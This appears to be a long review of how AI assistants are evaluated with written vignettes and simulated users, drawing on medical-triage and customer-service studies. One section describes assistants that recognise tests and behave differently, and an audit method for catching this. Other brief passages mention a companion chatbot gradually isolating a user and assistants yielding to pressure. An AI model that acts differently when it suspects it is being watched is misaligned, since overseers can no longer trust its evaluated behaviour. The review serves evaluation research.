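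| It gives in to pressure | Visible only for pressure that fits in the first message | Visible if the simulated user pushes back |
| It does harm gradually | Hidden | Visible in a long conversation, if the user reacts realistically |
| It misjudges urgency with all the facts | Visible, at low cost | Visible, but mixed with the effects of questioning |
| An irrelevant detail changes its advice | Visible, at low cost | Hard to isolate, because the conversations diverge |

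The case of the woman whose headache began on the stairs can easily produce the first three kinds of failure. An assistant may never ask how the headache began, settle on migraine after her first message, or be told about the stairs and still recommend a painkiller later. Missing facts accounted for most of GPT-4's loss in CRAFT-MD, and one model in *MedRoundsQA* stopped after five of its 20 turns.

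The same faults appear outside medicine. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tests agents that operate apps for a user, and some of its tasks leave out a necessary detail or can't be done. Agents often went ahead without contacting the user, as if the request were complete. Others forgot earlier requirements.

Pressure is a partial exception, because a vignette can include some of it. Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, the share of responses that differed from the basic variant rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. The remark had no detectable effect on under-triage in the clear cases. But a user can't object to the assistant's advice in a single message sent before the assistant has given any. The woman with the headache might reply to "go to hospital" by saying that her sister thinks it's a migraine and she would rather sleep, and then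 repeat this. A simulated user can do this only if somebody designs it to. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that, by default, simulators push back less often than people do when a conversation goes wrong.

Gradual harm is the hardest kind to test for. For example, a user might tell a companion chatbot that work is exhausting, then that friends don't understand, and weeks later that the chatbot is the only one worth talking to. Each reply could be kind and reasonable, so an evaluator who scores the replies separately would find nothing wrong, even though the conversation as a whole helps the user withdraw from other people.

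The mental-health tests from 2026 offer only indirect evidence about harm that develops over weeks. Ramaswamy and colleagues' suicide vignettes test only whether a safeguard responds to one message. A longer simulation could show such harm, but only if the simulated user gets worse when a real person would. *The Average Patient* (2026) points out that benchmarks for mental-health patient simulators measure whether a transcript looks plausible and don't compare the simulated answers with real people's answers to the same items. A simulated patient can therefore seem plausible to a rater and still be too resilient, in which case a harmful assistant would pass.

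### Failures that vignettes find for less

With a vignette, an evaluator can change one detail and keep everything else the same. The clearest example in the ChatGPT Health study is a vignette in which a patient had thought of a method of suicide. A banner with the number of a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 variants with symptoms only and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. The laboratory results had no bearing on the danger, so the safeguard was unreliable. In a conversation, the extra results could have changed the assistant's next question and everything after it, which would have made the cause harder to find.

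Vignettes can just as easily support too broad a conclusion. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven suicide scenarios in two versions each, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the banners as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The supplementary data show 16 banners in 96 responses when the patient had a method in mind, and 23 in 96 when the patient had active suicidal thoughts without one. All 16 came from a single vignette and all 23 from a single scenario. The data are therefore good evidence that the banner appeared erratically, but they only weakly support the claim that it appeared more often in less dangerous cases.

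The reported effect of the relatives' remarks also warrants caution. According to the abstract, most of the changes in borderline cases were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, just over half.

Vignettes take little work to run, which is still a strong reason to use them. Five people collected the 960 main responses in three days through an ordinary website. A conversation test of the same size would need a simulator, a disclosure rule and a check on what each simulated patient said, and its results would vary more between runs. For testing something like whether the assistant identifies ketoacidosis as an emergency, a conversation adds work and noise.

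### Failures that the simulator creates

Mohammadi and colleagues write that a simulated patient's responses determine what evidence the interviewer can get and how much effort it takes. Mistakes in those responses can therefore raise or lower the assistant's score. An invented symptom can mislead a good assistant, and a bad assistant can score well if the patient reveals the diagnosis. Mansouri and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask raters whether the patient had mentioned a symptom outside the record, made an impossible claim, or revealed the diagnosis.

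Simulated patients can also be too agreeable. *MentalHospital* (2026) tests for this by asking its psychiatric patients questions with a false premise. For example, an interviewer might ask when the voices started, although the record mentions no voices. A patient that answers "last winter" has invented a symptom of psychosis, and its answer falsely supports the interviewer's assumption.

Small error rates add up over a conversation. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) describes patients built to test a decision aid for antidepressants. A judge model compared 8,210 of their statements about medical facts with the patients' profiles, and found 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. In the 100 conversations used to check the judge against people, patients expressed about 18 such facts each. If errors were independent, the share of conversations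 with at least one would be:

1 − 0.966^18 ≈ 46%

The true share of conversations containing an error is probably lower, because errors cluster. Distracted patients often made unsupported statements, while combative ones said so little that they had few chances to be wrong. Most errors may also be harmless, but an average accuracy of 96.6% doesn't mean 96.6% of conversations are sound.

Replacing the model that plays the user can change the result even when the assistant stays the same. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran the shop tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the assistant. It completed 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have been better at the role, or it may have seen the tasks in training. In *AppWorld-UL*, the score of an agent based on GPT-5.5 ranged from 39.2 to 44.5 with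 three different models as the user. The paper describes this as stable and reports only 4 incorrect replies among 312. Even so, a five-point gap between two agents would mean little if different models had played their users.

Evaluators' checks on their simulators can miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users working with AI agents on projects such as web apps and games. Some users approved broken work, stopped early or gave all their requirements at the start. Others made excuses for one favoured agent. Another user's irritation with the original agent became a permanent trait, so the user kept complaining even when a new agent did everything right.

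Of four existing sets of checks, two caught six of the ten faults, one caught five, and one, adapted from Zhou, Sun and colleagues' comparison of simulators with people, caught none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. Some overall scores were higher for users told to accept broken work. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also designed a new set of checks, which caught all ten faults. This is encouraging, but it is not independent evidence because the same team chose the faults.

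### When the assistant recognises a test

A test can also mislead if the assistant recognises it as a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models behaved differently when they recognised an evaluation. The ChatGPT Health prompt was easy to recognise as a test because few patients ask for a letter from A to D and a confidence score. A simulated user removes those clues but adds others. The simulated customers in Seshadri and colleagues' study, for example, were more polite than real people and asked more questions.

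An assistant that recognizes it is being tested could score higher or lower than it otherwise would. It might be more cautious than usual because it expects a safety test, or give a bare best guess because it expects an exam. The score alone doesn't show which has happened.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes two ways to check whether its audits are realistic. Each audit continues a real session between a user and an agent. In the first check, a judge model compares an audit transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic. Ten of the 30 real sessions used for comparison contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify the audits simply by looking for bad conduct. The second check compares each continuation with the session it came from, to see whether the additions made it less realistic.

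The second check scans every transcript for signs that the agent suspects a test and labels each one "yes", "no" or "unsure". It misses agents that recognise the test but do not say so, so a "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes". Similarly, in the realism comparison, a transcript that convinces the judge may still contain a clue that the agent notices.

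## Do results with simulated users predict results with real people?

Results with simulated users only partly predict results with real people. In the largest comparisons, assistants tended to score higher with simulated users than with people, and the simulators were poor at identifying the cases that people would find hard. Simulators fitted to real conversations about the same kind of task gave the best predictions.

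Researchers call the difference between results with simulated users and results with real people the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. If an assistant scores ten points too high on every case in simulation, an evaluator can subtract ten points. But correcting the average won't help if simulated users have trouble with different cases than real people do.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean and colleagues ran the most direct medical test, giving the same ten scenarios to people, simulated patients and the models alone. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, and revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

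The 1,298 participants each read one or two scenarios, written as if the illness were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. Its prompt contained the whole case, a statement that it had no medical knowledge, and instructions to use everyday language, keep its messages short and never invent symptoms.

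| | Models alone | Simulated users | Participants using a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the correct disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

Scores on conditions were at least 60 points lower when real people used the models than when the models worked alone, but only 34 points lower with simulated users. Scores on dispositions also fell with real people, while simulated users did about as well as the models alone.

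Across all four groups, people chose the correct disposition 43.0% of the time, and those who used a model did no better than the control group, who had none. Both model users and the control group tended to choose less urgent care than the scenario required. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. An evaluator who compared the simulated users' 57.3% with people's 43.0% would have wrongly expected these assistants to improve people's decisions.

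The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for participants were also hard for the simulated users. For each model, they fitted a line relating the participants' accuracy on each scenario to the simulated users' accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that the two rise by equal amounts, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated accuracy does not predict human accuracy. For conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+. For dispositions, they were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20.

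The disposition slopes indicate better prediction than their size suggests. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right disposition either every time or never, so each slope mostly compares those two groups of scenarios. A slope of 0.33 means that participants using GPT-4o did about 33 points better where the simulated users always succeeded than where they always failed. But each slope is based on only ten scenarios, and the uncertainty interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.58. The slopes for conditions are at least as uncertain, so the study could have missed a modest relationship there.

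The all-or-nothing pattern is also a fault in the simulator. A language model given the same prompt probably describes a case in much the same way each time, whereas two people who read the same scenario may emphasise different things.

Written examination questions predicted results with real people no better than simulated users did. Bean and colleagues selected 236 licensing questions about the same conditions. The models scored higher on these questions than the participants did on their tasks in 56 of 60 comparisons, and the models' scores were largely unrelated to how well the participants did.

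### Where GPT-4o's correct answers went

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it was given the scenario text. It mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, and fewer than 34.5% of the participants who used it named one at the end. The rate fell by 29 percentage points from the scenario text to the conversations, and by at least 31 more from the conversations to the participants' final answers.

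The three models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Participants had to choose among the suggestions, and 38.7% of the conditions they wrote down were correct, which is hardly better than choosing from the suggestions at random.

Some of this last loss may come from the wording of the question, which asked participants to name every condition that had influenced their decision. A person can sensibly go to hospital without knowing the word "haemorrhage". But the control group answered the same question, so the wording can't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

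The simulated users probably lost fewer answers at this stage. Their 60.7% isn't far below 68.6%, the average share of human conversations in which the three models mentioned a relevant condition. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove the knowledge, so it may still recognise the most likely suggestion on a list.

The transcripts contain behaviour that a cooperative simulator is unlikely to produce. Several participants asked mostly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One participant appears to have held back information to test the model's suggestions. Another explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In another,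 the model recommended calling Australia's emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK.

Bean and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants in the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario, and they present this as inconsistency in the model. However, only one of the two had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain part of the difference. A simulated patient would reproduce that part only if it sometimes left this fact out.

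These results are stronger evidence against one simulator than against simulation in general. Its patients had no rule for what to disclose and no personality, and the same model played all of them. The assistants date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, which might lose fewer answers at either stage.

### 451 people in place of a simulated customer

In customer service, researchers can replace the simulated user with a person and keep everything else the same. Zhou and colleagues did this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, using 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three human conversations per task, all with an assistant based on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer, including four that other researchers had trained to act like users or sound human.

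The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, according to τ-bench's automatic check. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. It did worse with the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those simulators' difficulty following complicated instructions, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

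One task shows how a simulated customer makes the assistant's work easier. The customer wants to return an air purifier, and the assistant asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed only a name and postcode, got an authentication error, and was later unsure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. The GPT-4o customer gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns by confirming the item, the order and the refund method in one message.

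Zhou and colleagues combine several such differences into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. The first four components cover behaviour: style (D1), how much information the user gives at a time (D2), questions and expressions of doubt (D3), and reactions when things go wrong (D4). Each component averages several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

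score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 29.0% of the human customers' messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. The score is 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or 6.7. For polite messages, the shares were 15.3% and 49.0%, which gives a score of 47.6.

The fifth component is calibration error. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, take the gap between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people at each level, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks. The sixth, Eval, measures how closely the simulator's answers to a satisfaction survey match those of people. The index is the plain average:

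USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + Eval) / 6

DeepSeek-V3.1 came first with 76.0. When the researchers compared separate groups of people with one another in the same way, the average was 92.7.

The index depends little on whether a simulator gives the right success rate, because calibration is only one of six components. If the calibration error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the index falls by less than two points. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge as a weakness that D4 counts words of anger or changes of plan anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the assistant has just made a mistake.

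An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator what it is doing wrong. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, and the share of messages with a dash rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 6% and 1.7% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. These results show that correcting one habit can make others worse, though they come from one prompt for one model, and a better prompt might work.

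The success rates themselves warrant some caution because participants often disagreed with the automatic check. They judged that the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations the check failed, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the check passed. The check also doesn't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. It passed 81% of the conversations in which, according to the participants, company policy ruled out the request and the assistant clearly explained this.

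A simulated user's opinion is a poor substitute for people's judgements. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 overrated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

### Whose behaviour does the simulator match?

A simulator may resemble some people more than others, so "real people" is too broad a standard. Seshadri and colleagues tested for such differences with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who worked through shop tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the assistant. To select 18 tasks, the researchers first ran every shop task five times with a simulated customer, then chose three at each success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5.

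With this selection, the simulated success rate averages exactly 50%. American participants averaged 45.2%, so the overall gap was small, but it was much larger at particular levels of difficulty. People succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where the simulated customers had always failed, and in only 39.0% on tasks where the simulated customers had succeeded three times out of five.

Part of the first gap is probably a statistical effect. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), so some of the "impossible" tasks would have looked easier if the researchers had run the simulator again. This effect is much weaker in the middle of the scale and is unlikely to explain the second gap.

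The match was worse for some groups. Among Americans of all ages, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Calibration error was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, it grew to almost 19 points, although only 22 Black participants were in that age group. The study can't separate the effects of race and dialect because it recruited the two groups by both.

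Outside the United States, all the participants were aged 18 to 34, so the table covers only that age range.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration error | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The differences between countries deserve less weight than the difference between dialects. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, and each row covers only about 40 people with four tasks each, or fewer than 30 conversations per level of difficulty. Calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so chance variation adds to it instead of cancelling out, and even a perfect simulator would show an error of several points.

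Results also depend on which model simulates the user. On the full set of shop tasks, results with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as the customer differed by nine points, about twice the average gap between simulated and American customers on the 18 selected tasks.

Failures with simulated users also had a different mix of causes from failures with real people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They attributed 48.9% of the simulated failures to the assistant alone and 40.0% to the user alone. With real people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the assistant's execution and might overlook how it handles a customer who is vague or mistaken.

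Their results on prompting are a little more encouraging than those of Zhou and colleagues. Telling the simulated customers to be less polite reduced the calibration gap for some of the groups that the simulation had matched worst.

### Simulators fitted to real conversations

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, report some of the best agreement between simulated and human results. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants, either on a maths problem or on a document such as an email or a story. Each person rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then simulated the same users in conversations with the same assistants, and a judge model rated those conversations.

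The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups per task, such as one assistant on one level of maths problem, and calculated the correlation between the human and simulated averages. With a plain prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When the prompt included a profile of the user, it rose to 0.77 for maths and 0.70 for documents. A profile might include how long the person's messages are, how often they ask for clarification and how they give feedback.

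The judge model limits how high these figures can go. Its ratings of the real conversations had a correlation with the users' own ratings of 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. For maths, replacing the person with a simulated user therefore reduced accuracy only slightly further. Each simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with more than five dollars for one with a real person.

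But Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same conversation that the simulator had to re-enact. A strong correlation therefore shows that a simulator can replay known users fairly well, which is easier than predicting how new users will behave. Averaging results by group also removes much of the variation between people. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases, and in 35.3% only one of them reached the correct answer.

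*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) is a harder test because it uses questions left out of the simulated user's training. People answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained the simulated user on the human conversations from 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation across questions between each method's estimates and the accuracy people reached with the assistant. IQA-EVAL is an earlier simulator that relies on a prompt alone.

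| Method | GPT-4o as assistant | Llama 3.1 8B as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Written question, letter answer | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Written question, free-text answer | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| New simulator before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| New simulator after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Conversations with an untrained simulator predicted people's results no better, and mostly worse, than sending the assistant the written question and letting it answer freely. The untrained simulator rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training the simulator partly corrected this and produced the best predictions for both assistants, though for Llama the improvement over the written question was small.

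An untrained simulator may miss some of the ways people's conversations with an assistant go wrong. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 cases in which GPT-4o always answered the written question correctly but a person using it got the answer wrong. GPT-4o had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of them. Often the person had asked a related but different question or left out essential information. In the medical experiment, by contrast, at least half the loss came after GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition. A simulator may therefore have to imitate different human weaknesses in different tasks.

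The training required thousands of human conversations, and the researchers tested the simulator with the same two assistants and the same kind of participant. Anyone using it to test a new assistant has to assume that people will treat that assistant much as they treated the old ones.

### Does a simulator that sounds human predict outcomes?

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether a simulator leads to the same test results as real users (concurrent validity) and checking whether its conversations resemble theirs (content validity). The paper's framework, realsim, checks content validity by comparing about 1,000 real conversations in 16 subject areas with simulated ones on the same tasks. It compares them along eight dimensions, including the user's goals, feedback, emotions, personal disclosures and typing errors.

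Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when it played "a human user" and 2,102 when it had a persona suited to the task. The personas also made personal disclosures less like those of real users. GPT-5.2's distance from real users rose from 58.0 to 91.5, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 100 means no overlap. Profiles had helped in *SimulatorArena*, perhaps because they came from real users, while these personas came from a language model.

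UserLM, which was trained on real users' messages, came closest to people on most of realsim's dimensions but ranks in the bottom third of the 31 simulators on the User-Sim Index. The two tests favour different strengths. Some of realsim's real conversations come from the collection that UserLM was trained on, while the User-Sim Index uses τ-bench, where the simulated customer has to follow a detailed brief. A simulator that is realistic in open-ended chat can therefore be unrealistic when it has to follow a script, such as one for requesting a refund.

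*ConvApparel*, a collection of shopping conversations between people and AI systems, includes three checks on simulated users. The first compares statistics of real and simulated conversations, and the second uses a program trained to tell them apart. The third is a counterfactual test, in which a simulator trained only on conversations with a good assistant is then run with a bad one. In this test, the most advanced simulator changed its behaviour much as real shoppers did. This check comes closest to what an evaluator needs, because simulators are meant to show how users would react to an assistant they haven't tried.

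The scores published by Zhou and colleagues allow a direct comparison of realism and prediction. The behaviour column is the average of D1 to D4.

| Simulated customer | Behaviour (higher is closer to people) | Calibration error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 91.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 0.172 |
| UserLM-8b | 54.6 | 0.140 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.3 | 0.081 |

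Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, but its success rates matched those of real people as closely as a second group of people would have. Across all 31 simulators, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.15. It is close to zero without the four specialised simulators. If realistic behaviour led to accurate success rates, the correlation would be strongly negative.

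That doesn't prove realism is useless, because most of the calibration errors lie in a narrow range and are uncertain by 0.02 or 0.03, which would hide a moderate relationship. Calibration error is also a lenient measure of prediction, since it compares averages within each level of difficulty. If a simulator fails on one task where people succeed and succeeds on an equally difficult task where people fail, the two mistakes cancel.

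Some kinds of realism also seem to matter more than others. In *SimulatorArena*, imitating only a user's writing style, such as grammar and punctuation, did little to improve agreement with human ratings. For maths, the best results came from imitating how the user interacts, such as how much they write at once and whether they ask for clarification. This makes sense, because a language model can understand a message full of typos but can't use a fact the message leaves out.

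### The people were acting too

Most of the people in these studies were also playing a part. Bean et al. gave them an imaginary illness, Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. gave them a shopping or travel problem, and Chang et al. gave them a question. They could pick a maths problem or writing topic that interested them only in *SimulatorArena*.

Human results may look worse than they should because participants have to learn their problem from a page of instructions, and someone who overlooks a line may ask for the wrong refund. Seshadri and colleagues attributed most of the failed human conversations to the user alone, and some of those failures may have come from misread instructions. A real customer usually knows which item is faulty, so a simulator that follows its instructions exactly may be closer to a real customer in this respect than a paid participant is. But a real customer may also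 have lost the order number, be angry before the conversation starts or give up halfway, and participants and simulators have little reason to behave in these ways.

Quality control can also distort the human benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had not played their role properly or had answered the survey carelessly. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good conversations in a set of 51 that one of the researchers had labelled. If the rejected participants were unusually terse or confused, the filter removed some of the behaviour the comparison was meant to capture.

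Conversations with people who have a genuine problem would avoid the role-playing. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) note in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* that people increasingly use health chatbots to assess their symptoms, so such conversations should become more common in medicine. They can show how worried patients write. But because nobody wrote a case record beforehand, researchers would also need the results of a later examination to find out what the patients left out.

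## Do the two methods rank assistants in the same order?

The two methods usually rank assistants in the same order when the assistants differ widely in quality, but they agree much less reliably when the assistants are close. Most published reversals involve small gaps in quality, and many could be due to chance.

A fall in scores changes the order only if some assistants lose more than others. In an invented example, assistant A knows more medicine, assistant B asks better questions, and neither is ever right without the facts.

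| | Correct with all the facts | Obtains the facts | Correct in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Assistant B | 80% | 80% | 64% |

Assistant A leads assistant B by 10 points on vignettes but trails by 19 in conversation, because B's advantage in questioning (0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6) is larger than A's advantage in knowledge (0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1). If both had obtained the facts in 60% of conversations, their scores would have fallen from 90% and 80% on vignettes to 54% and 48% in conversation, and A would still be ahead.

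### Counting the pairs that agree

Kendall's tau (τ) is a common measure of rank agreement. For each pair of assistants, the evaluator checks whether both methods put the same one ahead. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are n assistants, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and equal numbers of agreements and disagreements give 0. Some researchers report Spearman's correlation instead. It has the same range but is calculated from the ranks themselves, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.

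The CRAFT-MD results of Johri and colleagues make a convenient example. These are the scores with answer options.

| Model | Vignette | Conversation | Opening complaint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0% | 62.7% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7% | 46.7% | 43.5% |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 63.7% | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 39.5% | 31.9% | 30.4% |

The four models form six pairs. All six pairs have the same order on vignettes and in conversation, so Kendall's τ = 6/6 = 1. GPT-3.5 and Mistral swap places between the vignettes and the opening complaint, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without answer options, the order is also the same on vignettes and in conversation, except that the bottom two models tie at 6.6%.

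Other medical tests give similar results. In the study based on JAMA's clinical challenges, four models kept their order when the conversation ended with answer options. Without the options, Llama 3 70B finished 2.2 points ahead of GPT-4o. VeriSim's seven doctor models kept the same order with clear and with difficult simulated patients, although every model scored at least 15 points lower with the difficult ones. In KlinikeBench, the two DeepSeek models swapped places between the written intake and the conversation, but they were only about one case apart on the written intake.

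These orders are fairly easy to preserve. GPT-4 beat LLaMA-2-7b by more than 42 points on vignettes, and only a very poor test would reverse that order.

### Two changes of order in medical tests

Bean and colleagues report that the top-ranked model differed between answers to full scenarios and conversations with participants. Given the full scenarios, Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of its answers, GPT-4o in 94.7% and Command R+ in 90.8%. In the conversations, Command R+ ranked first with 73.2%, followed by Llama 3 with 67.0% and GPT-4o with 65.7%. Two of the three pairs changed order, so Kendall's τ is −0.33.

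The conversation figures are each uncertain by about 6 points, so the 7.5-point gap between Command R+ and GPT-4o has a margin of error of about 8.4 points (√(5.7² + 6.2²)), and the true gap could be zero. Command R+ also lost its lead by the end of the task, when the people who used it wrote down the fewest relevant conditions. The ranking also depends on the measure. When the models worked alone, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions but worst at choosing a disposition.

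In the triage replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the top model changed with every format.

| Format | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.8% |
| Original wording, prose | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7% |
| Patient's wording, letter | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% |
| Patient's wording, prose | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 81.7% |

Every format was a single message, so conversation can't have caused these changes. The models were also hardly ranked to begin with, since four of the six scored exactly 80.8% with the original prompt. A single vignette is worth 1.7 points, so one changed result could separate tied models.

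The interface used to query an assistant can also affect its rank. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares nine benchmarks' rankings of systems queried through a programming interface with their rankings of the same systems queried through the ordinary chat window. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of rankings averages 0.52 and ranges from 0.07 to 0.96. Some of the reversals that evaluators attribute to simulated users may therefore come from other differences in the set-up.

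### Larger comparisons of static and interactive scores

The best evidence that the two methods agree comes from search engines. The static method scores each system's results against documents that assessors have marked as relevant. *SimEval-IR* (2026) compares this method with simulated searchers on ten retrieval systems and four datasets. Three kinds of simulator that take relevance into account ranked the systems much as the static method did, with a rank correlation (tau) of at least 0.77 on every dataset. A cruder simulator that considers only a result's position on the page matched the static ranking little better than chance. When the researchers left out individual simulators, the best system always stayed first, but the order in the middle of the ranking changed.

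This is a lenient test, because a simulator that responds to relevance will tend to prefer systems with high relevance scores. *AutoSim* (2026) instead ranks twelve conversational search systems by the simulated user's satisfaction, and compares that ranking with one by NIST, the US standards institute. Tau was 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.90, so even with twelve systems the agreement could be anywhere from modest to excellent.

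In some other fields, static scores agree much less with human rankings. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) compares several automatic measures with people's judgements of conversational recommenders. Recall, which checks whether the system's suggestions include a known correct item, had a Spearman correlation of less than 0.1 with the human ranking. Two versions of iEvaLM, which uses simulated users, reached about 0.18 and 0.52.

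However, a simple measure of how varied a system's wording is reached a rank correlation of about 0.80 in the same comparison, although it doesn't measure how good the recommendations are. Perhaps the better recommenders also happened to use more varied wording. A high rank correlation across a few systems is therefore weak evidence that a measure captures what matters.

For voice assistants, *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) finds that none of 20 static tests tracks users' preferences well, with the highest tau at 0.33. It also notes that some static tests of text models correlate strongly with interactive results. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares a multi-turn test with existing leaderboards and finds a tau of 0.60 with LMArena (which ranks models by users' votes), 0.40 with a set of hard science questions and 0.00 with a web-research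 test. These figures cover only five models, and the leaderboards test different skills, so they provide little evidence about the effect of conversation.

A possible compromise is to record a conversation with one assistant and replay the user's messages to the others. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests this and finds that it biases the results. When one assistant had passed a scenario and another had failed it, replaying the user messages from the passed conversation to the assistant that had failed tended to turn its fail into a pass. Replaying messages from the failed conversation tended to have the opposite effect on the assistant that had passed. The recorded user had been reacting to the original assistant, so the messages partly reflected how well that assistant had done.

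### Different simulators, same assistants

Changing the simulator can change scores substantially while leaving much of the ranking the same. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports results for four models on a later version of τ-bench, with three different models playing the customer. GLM-4.5-Air's success rate in the shop tasks was 57.0% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Sonnet 5. But the four models ranked in the same order with all three customers in the telecoms tasks, and the same model came first with all three in the shop tasks, though once by only 0.2 points.

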